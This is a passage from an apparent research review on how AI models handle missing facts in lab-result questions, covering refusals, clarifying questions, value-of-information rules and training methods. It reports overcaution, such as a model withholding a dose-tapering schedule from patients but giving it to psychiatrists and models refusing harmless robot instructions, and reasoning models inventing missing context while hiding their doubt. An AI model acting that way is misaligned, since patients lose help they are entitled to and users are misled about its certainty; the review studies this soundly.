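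The removal did not cover other wordings. Searches for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" (LFT means liver function test) still produced summaries, which Google said it was reviewing. Storyboard18 reports that these summaries also disappeared within hours, but that Google still offered to answer in AI Mode. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* describes AI Mode as a chatbot-like interface within the search engine.

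Blocking particular queries is a poor fix because people can word the same question in countless ways, and because the same problem affects haemoglobin, thyroid hormones and many other tests. Blocking also denies an answer to people who have no result to misread, such as a nursing student revising for an exam. The replacement may be no better. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) found that users now saw short excerpts from ordinary search results, which could easily quote one laboratory's range with as little context as the AI summary. A program that recognised the test and looked up which facts its normal range depends on would catch most wordings and could cover other tests.

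One of the charity's objections would apply even if Google had known every user's interval. Vanessa Hebditch, the charity's director of communications and policy, pointed out that the summaries didn't warn that people with normal test results can still have serious liver disease. A chatbot that refuses only when the interval is missing would still need to give that warning when it has the interval.

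### Flat, specific and partial refusals

Suppose someone writes "My ALT is 50, is that normal?" A model could decline to give a verdict in several ways:

| Response | Sample reply |
| --- | --- |
| Flat refusal | "I can't interpret laboratory results. Please speak to your doctor." |
| Refusal that names what is needed | "I can't tell you whether 50 is normal without the range printed next to it on your report." |
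| Partial refusal | "ALT is an enzyme that leaks into the blood when liver cells are damaged. Upper limits differ between laboratories and are often higher for men, so I can't say whether 50 is normal for you." |

A refusal that names the missing fact works as a clarifying question if the user can reply, has the report to hand, and would get a verdict after supplying the range. It does not work as one in a search summary, where nobody can reply, or when the model would refuse even with the range. By refusing, Meyer and colleagues may mean only a refusal that works as a question, in which case their abstract and conclusion agree. A direct question is still better because it makes clear that the conversation can continue.

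A partial refusal is more useful to someone who can't find the range, and people also seem to resent it less. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 participants judged 3,840 query-response pairs. Giving general information without actionable details reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The queries were potentially harmful, and the model was withholding something it could have provided. Users might be more forgiving of a model that lacks a fact. The study also measured what people thought of the replies, not whether they were better off.

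### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether models decline to answer when they should. The researchers tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some questions lack a necessary detail. For example, a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks for the right dose without saying what the dog weighs. Others have a false premise, concern recent events or have no known answer. The researchers also made new incomplete questions from maths and science tests by deleting everything before the final question.

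The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstained. Recall varied from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Average recall barely changed across three sizes of Llama 3.1, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

Training models to reason made them worse at declining to answer. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, even in maths and science. They often invented the missing context. Their written reasoning expressed doubt more often than their final answers did, so some of that doubt never reached the user. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions but left abstention unchanged or reduced it. An instruction describing when not to answer helped both reasoning and ordinary models.

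These results support refusal less strongly than they might seem to. Kirichenko and colleagues count any reply that avoids a direct answer as an abstention, including one with caveats or a partial answer. If a model told the owner to multiply the dog's weight in kilograms by 5 mg, it would presumably count as abstaining, although the owner could work out the dose. So low recall mostly means that models answered as if nothing were missing, and they could raise it without refusing. The models tested, which include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are also old now. The judge that classified their replies was a small Llama model that agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

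### Recognising a problem without acting on it

A model might answer an unanswerable question because it doesn't detect the problem, or because it detects the problem and answers anyway. The second explanation seems to fit Su and Cardie's models, which called most ambiguous questions ambiguous but almost never refused to answer them. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, looked inside the models for the same gap between recognizing a problem and refusing to answer.

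Du and Hu used maths and code questions that have no valid answer. For example, cot(−540°) is undefined, but models sometimes answered 0. As a model reads a question, it computes thousands of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. They removed the variation that answerable questions share, then drew a line from the average point for answerable questions to the average point for impossible ones. Before the model had written a word, a question's position along this line predicted whether it was impossible. Across 11 open models, this prediction scored 0.939 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

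Earlier research had found another direction that governs whether models refuse harmful requests. Du and Hu compared the two with the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine between the direction that signals an impossible question and the direction that produces safety refusals averaged 0.087, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. That is an angle of about 85 degrees, so the signal has almost no connection to the safety refusal mechanism. The angle was much the same in models that had not yet been instruction-trained.

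To test whether the signal could affect behaviour, the researchers pushed four models' internal states along the "impossible" direction, or against it, while the models wrote their replies. In 10 of 24 combinations of model, question type and direction of push, the share of replies that changed was at least 30 percentage points higher than with a random push. All 10 combinations involved maths or code.

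An impossible question differs from an incomplete one because no extra context would give cot(−540°) a value, whereas a unit would settle the vitamin D question. The study came closest to testing missing facts with questions about passages that didn't contain the answer. The pushes had weaker effects on those questions, of 4 to 24 points where the researchers could measure them reliably. The researchers warn against treating the two kinds of question alike.

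Still, if missing facts work at all similarly, training a model to refuse dangerous requests won't teach it to stop when it lacks a reference interval. Developers would have to train that separately. Meyer and colleagues mention adding a rule instead. A program can check whether the user's message contains an interval without relying on the model to notice that one is missing and act on it.

### What refusal costs

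Telling patients to ask their doctor is less helpful when the doctor hasn't seen the result. Many US health organisations now release test results as soon as they are ready, because federal rules in force since April 2021 discourage delays. In *Patient-Friendly Test Results and Patient-Initiated Messaging Among Adult Outpatients*, patients looked at 829,902 results and saw 69.4% of them before their clinicians did. *Patient experiences with hereditary cancer genetic test result release* cites a survey of more than 8,000 patients in which 96% preferred to get results online, though 16.5% of those with abnormal results reported worry, compared with 5% of those with normal ones.

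These patients often have the interval on the same screen as the result. A refusal that says the interval is missing would delay them by a few seconds, while one that doesn't say what is missing could leave them without an explanation for days.

Someone who gets no answer may also turn to a worse source, such as a forum or another laboratory's website. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, and some people would find a better source instead. In a survey cited by the British Liver Trust, more than six in ten health charities said visits to their websites had fallen since AI summaries appeared, so removing a summary might send some readers back to those sites.

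The clearest evidence that withholding an answer can do harm comes from cases where no fact is missing. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) uses medical scenarios in which cautious training was likely to conflict with good care. Models received 22 of them in two versions, one from a patient and one from a doctor. In one scenario, a patient has ten days' supply of alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly, and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Claude Opus declined to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose in all five replies, but gave one to a psychiatrist in all five. It did warn the patient about stopping suddenly and suggest ways to get a short-term prescription.

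All five models that could be compared withheld more from patients than from professionals. On a 0-to-4 scale of harm from omission, the average gap was 0.38 points, or 0.22 according to a second AI judge. The scenarios were chosen to provoke withholding, and the two versions differed in more than who was asking, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to ordinary questions. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt the case for restricting chatbots to professionals, who have more colleagues and reference books to turn to than patients do.

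Refusals of harmless medical questions seem rare in ordinary chat. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four models in nine languages and counted replies that declined and gave no useful information. GPT-5.4 did this 0.06% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash never did. GPT-4o's overall rate was 0.44%, but it reached 2% in Zulu. Refusals were much more common in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), where 72 models controlled a simulated health robot and refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average. A model trained on the rule in Meyer and colleagues' abstract would presumably refuse far more laboratory questions than the chat models do now.

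### Results that need an urgent reply

Some results are so far from normal that the exact interval doesn't matter. Croal and Godber (2026), in *The communication of critical and unexpected pathology results*, give British laboratories suggested limits for contacting a clinician quickly, usually by telephone. These are some of the limits for adults:

| Test | At or below | At or above |
| --- | --- | --- |
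| Potassium (mmol/L) | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Sodium (mmol/L) | 120 | 160 |
| Glucose (mmol/L) | 2.5 | 25 |
| Calcium, adjusted (mmol/L) | 1.5 | 3.5 |

They also list haemoglobin below 50 g/L, or below 70 g/L if the red cells look normal, since that can mean blood loss or bone marrow failure. The list also includes counts below 30 × 10⁹ per litre for platelets, which help blood clot.

If a user reports a potassium of 6.8, the model should tell them to get medical help now, and only then ask about anything else. The result may be falsely high, because potassium leaks out of blood cells that burst in the tube, but a clinician has to check that with another sample. Laboratories set their own versions of these limits and may use higher ones for people on dialysis. The limits are meant for staff, and Croal and Godber advise laboratories to give critical results to the clinical team, not to the patient.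 But a patient who sees the result online may be the first to read it.

The model still needs to know or infer the unit. A calcium result of 10 is almost certainly in mg/dL, where it is normal, but in mmol/L it would be an extreme emergency. Potassium and sodium are easier because their two common units, mmol/L and milliequivalents per litre, give the same number.

A result inside these limits isn't necessarily safe. For troponin, the list has no number, only the local cut-off for a heart attack. If the user has chest pain, the model should tell them to call an ambulance whatever the result.

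## How to choose between asking, answering and refusing

A clarifying question is worth asking if the user's reply is likely to improve the answer enough to justify the interruption. Decision theorists call the expected improvement the value of information. Ronald Howard worked out how to calculate it in a 1966 paper, reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984).

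Howard imagined a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid, and calculated how much it should pay to learn each one. The rivals' bid was only twice as uncertain as the company's costs, but learning it was worth 27 times as much, because the company could use it to decide what to bid. The value of a fact depends on what someone can do with it, so a model that asks about whatever it is least sure of may not ask the most useful question.

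### The rule

In terms of losses, the value of a clarifying question is:

VoI = minₐ Σₘ p(m) L(a, m) − Σᵧ p(y) minₐ Σₘ p(m | y) L(a, m)

The model should ask if VoI > c. For the vitamin D question, the terms are:

- m is a possible value of the missing fact, here ng/mL or nmol/L, and p(m) is its probability
- a is an answer the model could give, such as "low"
- L(a, m) is the loss to the user if the model gives answer a and the fact is m
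- y is a possible reply to the clarifying question, p(y) is its probability, and p(m | y) is the probability of m after that reply
- c is the cost of asking

The first half of the formula is the expected loss from the best answer the model can give now. The second half is the expected loss if the model asks first, averaged over the replies it might get. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to language models, using gains instead of losses. The paper's system estimates the value of several possible questions, asks the best one, and repeats until no question is valuable enough to justify asking.

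### The vitamin D question in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a vitamin D result of 25 is in ng/mL, which makes it adequate, and a 30% chance that it is in nmol/L, which makes it low. Telling someone with a deficiency that they are fine has a harm score of 100. A false alarm scores 20, for the worry and perhaps a wasted appointment. A refusal scores 12, because the user has to find the answer elsewhere.

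A clarifying question carries a penalty of 3 for the user's time and effort. One user in ten never replies and gets no answer, which adds a penalty of 20. An answer that covers both units carries a penalty of 1 for the time it takes to read, and 5% of users pick the wrong case.

| Response | Calculation | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent "normal" | 0.3 × 100 | 30 |
| Silent "low" | 0.7 × 20 | 14 |
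| Refusal | | 12 |
| Clarifying question | 3 + 0.1 × 20 | 5 |
| Two-case answer | 1 + 0.05 × (30 + 14) | 3.2 |

The most likely answer isn't always the best guess. Answering "low" without comment would be wrong 70% of the time, but it would do less than half as much harm on average as answering "normal" without comment, because its mistakes are less serious.

Refusing is better than either silent guess, but its loss is more than twice that of asking and nearly four times that of giving both cases. A developer who compared refusing only with guessing would choose to refuse, which may be why Meyer and colleagues recommend it.

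Whether the formula favors asking depends on which answers the model considers. If the model can only say "low" or "normal", its lowest possible loss without asking is 14. Learning the unit removes that loss, so asking is worthwhile even if the question itself adds a loss of 5. If the model can also give an answer covering both cases, its lowest possible loss without asking is 3.2. A question can then save at most 3.2, which is less than the 5 it adds, so the model should answer without asking first.

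If more than 9% of users picked the wrong case, asking would be better than the two-case answer, and if more than 25% did, even refusing would be better. The 5% figure may be optimistic, because only about half of American adults in one experiment recognised that a result was outside the range in a table, although matching a unit is easier than comparing a number with a range. Asking is better than refusing only if at least 55% of users reply, and in one of Google's studies only one participant in ten directly answered the chatbot's questions.

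### When another response wins

Changing one input at a time shows when each response is best. Bold marks the lowest expected loss in each row.

| Situation | Silent "normal" | Silent "low" | Refusal | Question | Two cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original numbers | 30 | 14 | 12 | 5 | **3.2** |
| 99% chance of ng/mL | **1** | 19.8 | 12 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 90% chance of nmol/L | 90 | **2** | 12 | 5 | 5.6 |
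| User can't reply | 30 | 14 | 12 | 23 | **3.2** |
| User can't find out the unit | 30 | 14 | **12** | 23 | 23 |
| Missed deficiency costs 500 | 150 | 14 | 12 | **5** | 9.2 |

When there is an obvious default, the model can use it, but a reassuring default requires much more certainty than an alarming one. Answering "normal" without naming the unit is better than answering for both units only if the unit is at least about 98% likely to be ng/mL. Answering "low" without naming the unit requires only a 75% chance that it is nmol/L. In either case, the model should name the unit it assumed, which adds only a few words.

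If the user can't reply, as with a search summary, asking is worse than refusing. Giving an answer for each of the two cases still works, because the user can check the unit themselves.

Refusing is the best choice when the user has no report and no other way to look up the unit. The table is based on the assumption that such a user would pick one of the two cases at random. A refusal that sends them to the clinic for the unit is better than leaving them to guess, though a two-case answer can end with the same advice.

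If a missed deficiency counts as a loss of 500, the 5% of users who pick the wrong case add enough loss to make asking better. This assumes that the loss from getting no reply stays at 20, which is doubtful because some of the people who leave without an answer are deficient too.

Suppose an answer depends on three yes-or-no facts, which makes eight cases. With the same reading penalty per case and the same 5% error rate per fact, listing the answers for all eight has a total penalty of about 10.3. Asking about the facts one by one has a penalty of about 13.6, which is worse than refusing, because more users drop out at each question. A single question that covers all three facts, such as a request for the printed range and units, still has a penalty of 5.

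The stakes are low when someone cooking pasta asks what temperature water boils at. A wrong answer might carry a loss of 1, and there may be a 10% chance that they live high enough for it to matter, so answering "100 °C" has an expected loss of 0.1. Asking a clarifying question, with a loss of 3, would be far worse, but the model can add "at sea level" with almost no loss.

A user who reports a glucose of 30 and feels confused needs emergency help whichever unit the reading is in, so knowing the unit wouldn't change the model's first piece of advice. If failing to get help is assigned a loss of 1,000 and one user in ten never answers a question about the unit, asking it first has an expected loss of 100, before counting the harm from delay. The unit becomes useful only after the model has told the user to get help.

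### Giving the cases and then asking

A model can also give the cases and then ask the question that would narrow them down, but this hardly helps for vitamin D. Suppose the question adds an average burden of 1 for users, and half of them reply, which corrects any wrong choice they made. The total burden is then 1 for the cases, 1 for the question and 1.1 for the remaining wrong choices, or 3.1, compared with 3.2 without the question.

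Combining a partial answer with a question is more useful when a list of every possible answer would be long. If an adult man says that his testosterone is 20 and asks whether that's normal, the model can say that 20 is normal in nmol/L but far too low in ng/dL, then ask for the reference range printed with his result. He can use this answer immediately, and his reply would settle the remaining uncertainty.

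### Answering first or asking first

Most research on clarifying questions assumes that the conversation ends when the model answers. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also considers conversations in which the user can correct a wrong answer. The paper's system, REVOIR, asks a question only if it estimates that the total value of asking and then answering is higher than the value of answering now. The value of answering now includes what a correction would add, minus a penalty for having to make it.

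The researchers tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous search questions, with a language model playing a user who had one meaning in mind. When the first answer was final, REVOIR gave more correct answers than models that were only prompted to reason about whether to ask. Two methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty came close, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. In another test, with a small Llama model, the simulated user could correct answers. REVOIR then asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections combined, while every other method needed more.

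This is good evidence for answering first when the user can recognise a wrong answer. Someone who wants to know who voiced the snake in the 1967 *Jungle Book* will notice if the model names the 2016 film. But someone who is told that a vitamin D of 25 is fine has no reason to object, because they asked without knowing the answer. They can correct the model only if it says which unit it assumed. Even then, with the original numbers, "normal, assuming ng/mL" matches the loss of 5 from asking a clarifying question only if five out of six users with results in nmol/L catch the mistake. An answer that covers both units doesn't depend on users catching a mistake.

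Answering first is also riskier when the model acts on its answer. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a detail from each of 84 agent tasks and then supplied it at set points during the work. In their model of the problem, the value of a late answer can't exceed

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t))

where C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depended on the missing detail. On a benchmark of tasks that use software tools, these are the shares of tasks that agents completed in at least one of three attempts:

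| Missing detail | Never supplied | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Supplied at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Which data to use | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |

Agents gained almost nothing from learning the goal halfway through or later. The groups were small, but agents that learned late which data to use did worse than agents that never learned it, perhaps because they had to undo their work. When the agents could choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, on average about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

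In a chat about a blood test, a wrong answer is easy to correct in the next message. Correcting it a month later helps much less if the user has already skipped an appointment.

### What agents gain by asking

The best measurements of how much asking helps come from agents, because a program can check whether a task succeeded. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks from three agent benchmarks and deleted one or two details from each, such as a deadline or a file name. They then ran agents on the incomplete tasks to see which deletions mattered. Some made every attempt fail, some made the outcome vary, and some were harmless because the agent worked out the missing detail. The final set has 285 incomplete tasks.

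A simulated user knew the deleted details and would supply them if asked. These are the results for four models on the 100 tasks that involve software tools. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts worked.

| Model | Full task | Detail missing | Missing, but can ask | Runs with a question | Gain per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
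| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

The last column divides the percentage points gained by the total number of questions. Asking recovered more than half of the lost success for the first three models, but GPT-5.2's questions gained on average less than half as many points as Sonnet's. The scores of 100% are by design, since the researchers kept only tasks that certain models could already do.

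Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Sonnet about how busy the user was. When told that the user was a busy executive, Sonnet asked 124 questions and its average progress through the tasks rose by 16.7 points. When told nothing about this, it asked 186 and gained 23.3 points. When told that the user was sitting and waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6 points. The first 62 extra questions therefore added about 0.11 points each, and the next 80 added about 0.03 each. The value-of-information rule compares the burden of a question with what that question adds, so an average over all the questions can make the last ones look more useful than they are.

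In *Ambig-SWE*, a study of software repair, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write vaguer versions of 500 real bug reports. Agents worked from the full report, the vague one alone, or the vague one with instructions to question a simulated user. Asking raised the share of bugs fixed by up to 74% over the vague report alone. When told to ask, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of their scores on the full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

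The agents were much worse at deciding whether to ask. When the instructions merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask any on 44% of the vague reports and asked needlessly on 8% of the full ones. Strong encouragement to ask cut these figures to 18% and 3%. The same encouragement made Llama ask questions on 93% of the full reports, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of these instructions. When the researchers required questions, Qwen asked about six per task and Sonnet 4 about four, and they fixed similar shares of the bugs (46% and 42%). Sonnet explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there.

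Simulated users answer every sensible question, which probably inflates these gains. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered study in which 76 people tried to get an AI system to reproduce a reference image. Participants got closer matches, answered fewer questions and spent less time with an assistant trained to ask the most valuable questions than with the untrained version.

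The general pattern in these results probably applies to factual questions too: missing facts make answers considerably worse, a few well-chosen questions recover much of the loss, and further questions add little. The sizes of the gains probably don't carry over, because the settings differ. A coding agent can often find a missing detail by searching the files, but a model can't find the unit on a patient's report that way. The simulated users also knew the missing details, which patients may not. And a chat about a blood test has no equivalent of a failed code test to reveal a wrong answer, so the model has less chance to discover that it should have asked.

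### Unknown losses, poor estimates and different users

The rule often gives the right choice even though nobody knows the true losses or probabilities. Nobody can say, for example, that a missed vitamin D deficiency is exactly five times as bad as a false alarm. But with the other numbers unchanged, the two-case answer is best whenever the probability that the unit is nmol/L is between about 2% and 75%, so a developer only needs to know that the probability falls in that range.

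A hidden fact can also be valued without probabilities. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses planning problems that a program can solve exactly, and values each hidden fact by the regret that could result from leaving it unknown. Checking every combination of facts against the WHO cutoffs for anaemia works similarly.

Models may also estimate the inputs badly. Dong and colleagues tested their rule on a guessing game in which a correct animal earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, the rule scored 5.01, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, worse than the 0 for never asking, presumably because the model overestimated what it would learn. Its probabilities were also less reliable for diagnoses than for animals, which is discouraging for medical use.

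Dong's system and REVOIR also have the weakness of looking only one question ahead. This can undervalue asking, because two answers can be worth more together than the sum of their separate values, as they were by a small margin in Howard's example. The difference can be larger when two facts change a verdict only in combination, as altitude and smoking can for anaemia. A model that evaluates one question at a time may then ask about neither.

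For common blood tests, laboratory specialists who write a table of deciding facts could also list how serious each mistake would be, so the model wouldn't have to make these estimates itself. The table wouldn't cover unusual questions, where the model's own rough estimates may still be better than always answering or always asking.

Users also differ in how easily they can answer a question. A nurse with the report open can give the unit in two seconds, while a tired parent on a phone may have to search through old emails. Wrong answers also harm some users more than others. For someone with severe health anxiety, the loss from a false alarm might be 100 instead of 20, which would make a silent "low" a worse guess than a silent "normal". REVOIR lets users set the penalty for asking questions, but few people would bother to do so before asking about one blood test. Giving the cases first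 and making the question optional is simpler, because the user can then decide whether a more exact answer is worth replying for.

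## How models are trained and instructed to handle missing context

Developers shape how a model responds to a missing fact by training it on scored replies and by writing instructions for it. If a quick answer to "My vitamin D is 25, is that low?" scores higher than a request for the unit, the model may learn to answer quickly even if its instructions are to ask.

### Why ordinary training can favour silent defaults

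Many chatbots learn from human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters read a conversation and rank several next replies. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings, and training then makes highly ranked replies more likely.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) point out in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that raters usually judge only the next reply. A clarifying question such as "Which unit does your report show?" looks unhelpful beside a direct answer such as "No, 25 is enough for most people", because the question only helps a turn later.

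Grading against an answer key can also reward guessing over asking for missing context. Suppose a benchmark has many vitamin D questions without units, and 70% of the results are in ng/mL. A model that always says "adequate" for a result of 25 scores 0.7 on average, while one that asks for the unit scores 0. An answer that gives a verdict for each possible unit may also score 0 if the grader expects a single verdict.

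It's less clear how much this explains the behaviour of real chatbots. Zhang and colleagues say their explanation is speculative, and Su and Cardie suspected the same cause but didn't test it.

In one example from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a user asked for a function to split a text file into words. One reply supplied code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another asked about such choices first. An AI judge rated the code as more helpful. Both replies scored zero for correctness, because the code was wrong and the clarifying question contained no code. The clarifying question scored clearly higher only when the scoring included a simulation of the rest of the conversation.

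Zhang and colleagues also used a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences to choose between clarifying questions. This helped one of three models and made little difference to the other two. So single-turn scores seem poor at picking out useful questions, but this experiment doesn't show that the scores favour answers over questions.

Together, these results show that scoring one reply at a time can undervalue clarifying questions. They don't show that this is why commercial chatbots rarely ask them, since developers don't publish exactly how they score replies. Some developers may already correct for this problem, and OpenAI's HealthBench gives points for seeking context.

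### Scoring a reply by what happens next

The main remedy is to simulate the rest of the conversation and score the first reply by how things turn out. Zhang and colleagues did this in six steps:

1. Take a question with several accepted answers, and treat each answer as a different user who wanted it.
2. Have the model write six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Have another model reply to each clarifying question as each user would.
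4. Have the first model give each user a final answer.
5. Score each first reply by the share of users who got the answer they wanted.
6. Train the model to prefer the replies with higher scores.

In symbols, the score of a first reply is:

score = (1/k) Σᵢ EM(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

Here k is the number of users, yᵢ is the answer that user i wanted and ŷᵢ is the one they got. EM is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer is chosen.

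For a vitamin D result of 25, the simulation would need two users, one for each unit:

| First reply | User with ng/mL | User with nmol/L | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "No, that's enough for most people." | Right | Wrong | 0.5 |
| "Do you take supplements?" | Right | Wrong | 0.5 |
| "Which unit does your report show?" | Right | Right | 1 |

The model would learn to ask for the unit but not about supplements, because asking about supplements scores the same as answering directly. If the result were 8, every reply would score 1, so the model would learn to say "low" straight away.

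The tie rule prevents only questions that help nobody. If only one of 100 simulated users had a result in nmol/L, asking would score 1 and answering directly would score 0.99. The model would learn to ask all 100 users a question that helps only one of them.

Zhang and colleagues trained three small open models and tested them on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA. The table shows F1 scores, which compare the answers the simulated users got with the ones they wanted:

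| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, scored by final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, scored by final answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Scoring by final answers beat the single-turn reward model in every comparison. But part of the gain from asking clarifying questions may come from hints in the simulated user's replies. Asking also raised Llama 2's score on the unambiguous questions, from 25.4 to 38.3, although these had only one accepted answer. The simulated user had access to that answer, and its replies could narrow the possibilities even though the researchers discarded any reply that stated the answer. A patient who asks whether 25 is low doesn't know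 the answer and so can't give such hints.

The models that could choose whether to ask for clarification did so on about 56% to 61% of the questions. Llama 2's choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate and 59.0% for a separate classifier. The training was evidently much better at teaching the model what to ask than when to ask.

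CollabLLM extends the simulation to longer conversations and adds the user's effort to the score:

R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's rating

Tokens are the word fragments the user must read and write, λ sets how heavily they count, and the rating covers qualities such as engagement. The system simulates several continuations of each reply and averages R over them.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on document writing, code and maths. Its accuracy on hard maths problems rose from 11.0% to 16.5%, while telling the model to ask questions, without this training, raised it to 12.5%. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

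### Training on deliberately hidden details

AmbigQA lists the possible answers to a question but not the facts the question lacks. In October 2026, M R and colleagues published a method that avoids this problem by starting with complete requests and hiding parts of them. Working on image generation, they had a model split detailed descriptions of photographs into separate details, such as the colour of a car, with a yes-or-no check for each. They then hid 1 to 15 details and had a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request.

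The assistant, based on the open model Qwen3-8B, asked one question at a time. A simulated user with the full description answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote a final description, and a judge counted how many of the hidden details it contained. The reward was:

u = hidden details recovered / details hidden

The researchers also tried weighting the details by importance, which made no difference to how the assistants ranked.

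For each request, the assistant held 32 separate conversations. Training compared each conversation's reward with the average for the group:

Aⱼ = uⱼ − ū

If one conversation recovered six of ten hidden details and the average was four, its A would be +0.2, and training would make everything the assistant wrote in it more likely. A detail that the assistant can easily guess from the request raises all 32 rewards about equally, so it mostly cancels out, and the remaining differences come largely from the questions.

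Some assistants trained with a patient simulated user, who answered every question, and others with an impatient one, who could stop at any point. The table shows the share of hidden details that each assistant recovered on 78 new requests from a patient user:

| Assistant | No questions allowed | One question per hidden detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 14.8% | 27.7% |
| Trained with a patient user | 13.6% | 78.2% |
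| Trained with an impatient user | 18.2% | 76.4% |

The first column, a control, shows that the trained assistants were barely better at guessing, if at all, so nearly all of the improvement came from their questions. Surprisingly, training with an impatient user gave no advantage with impatient users. The assistant trained that way recovered 65.9% of the details in that test, against 69.1% for the one trained with a patient user.

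Training used a fixed number of questions unless the user stopped early, so the assistant was never trained to decide when it had asked enough. When the trained assistants could choose when to stop, they usually asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

In the study, 76 people answered the assistant's questions and could stop whenever they liked. The assistant trained with a patient user cut the average number of answers per image from 4.9 to 2.8 and the average length of a round from 8.9 minutes to 7.3. But its questions were about 21 words longer, and the total number of words exchanged rose from 195 to 267. Counting only the questions would leave out this extra reading and writing.

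Answering questions modestly raised the similarity between the generated image and the target, by 0.016 with the trained assistant and 0.0085 with the untrained one, on a scale where identical images score 1. The researchers compared their assistant only with its untrained version, so the study can't show whether this method works better than others. Participants could also look at the target image throughout, which made the questions much easier to answer than a question about a blood test would be for someone who had left the report at home.

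Developers could apply the method to blood tests by taking complete laboratory reports, hiding the unit or the patient's sex, and rewarding correct verdicts. They would also need to leave some reports complete. Every request in the original training set lacked at least one detail, so asking a question was always justified. Patients sometimes provide every detail, and a model trained only on incomplete requests might ask for a unit that the user has already given.

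### Preventing needless questions

CollabLLM shows that training a model to ask clarifying questions can also make it ask needless ones. Wu and colleagues took the version they had trained on coding and tested it on questions about short passages, some of which were ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

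Whether this training is an improvement depends on how common ambiguous questions are. If 20 of every 100 questions were ambiguous, the training would add about seven useful clarifying questions and 14 needless ones.

CollabLLM's penalty for tokens doesn't prevent this, because it applies to length. A short needless question can cost less than a long answer, and a judge who rates engagement may even reward it. A more direct remedy is to subtract a fixed amount, c, for each question:

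reward = 1 if the final verdict is correct, otherwise 0, minus c × number of questions

Suppose again that 70% of users with a result of 25 have it in ng/mL, that the model's best guess is therefore right 70% of the time, and that users always reply:

| Vitamin D result | Answer now | Ask, c = 0 | Ask, c = 0.1 | Ask, c = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25, no unit | 0.7 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 8, no unit | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

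With no penalty for asking, training does not discourage the model from asking a pointless question about the 8. With a penalty of 0.1, the model learns to ask about the 25 and answer the 8. With a penalty of 0.4, it never asks.

This reward is still crude. Unlike the value-of-information rule, it treats a missed deficiency and a false alarm as equally bad. A model could also reduce its penalty by packing five questions into one.

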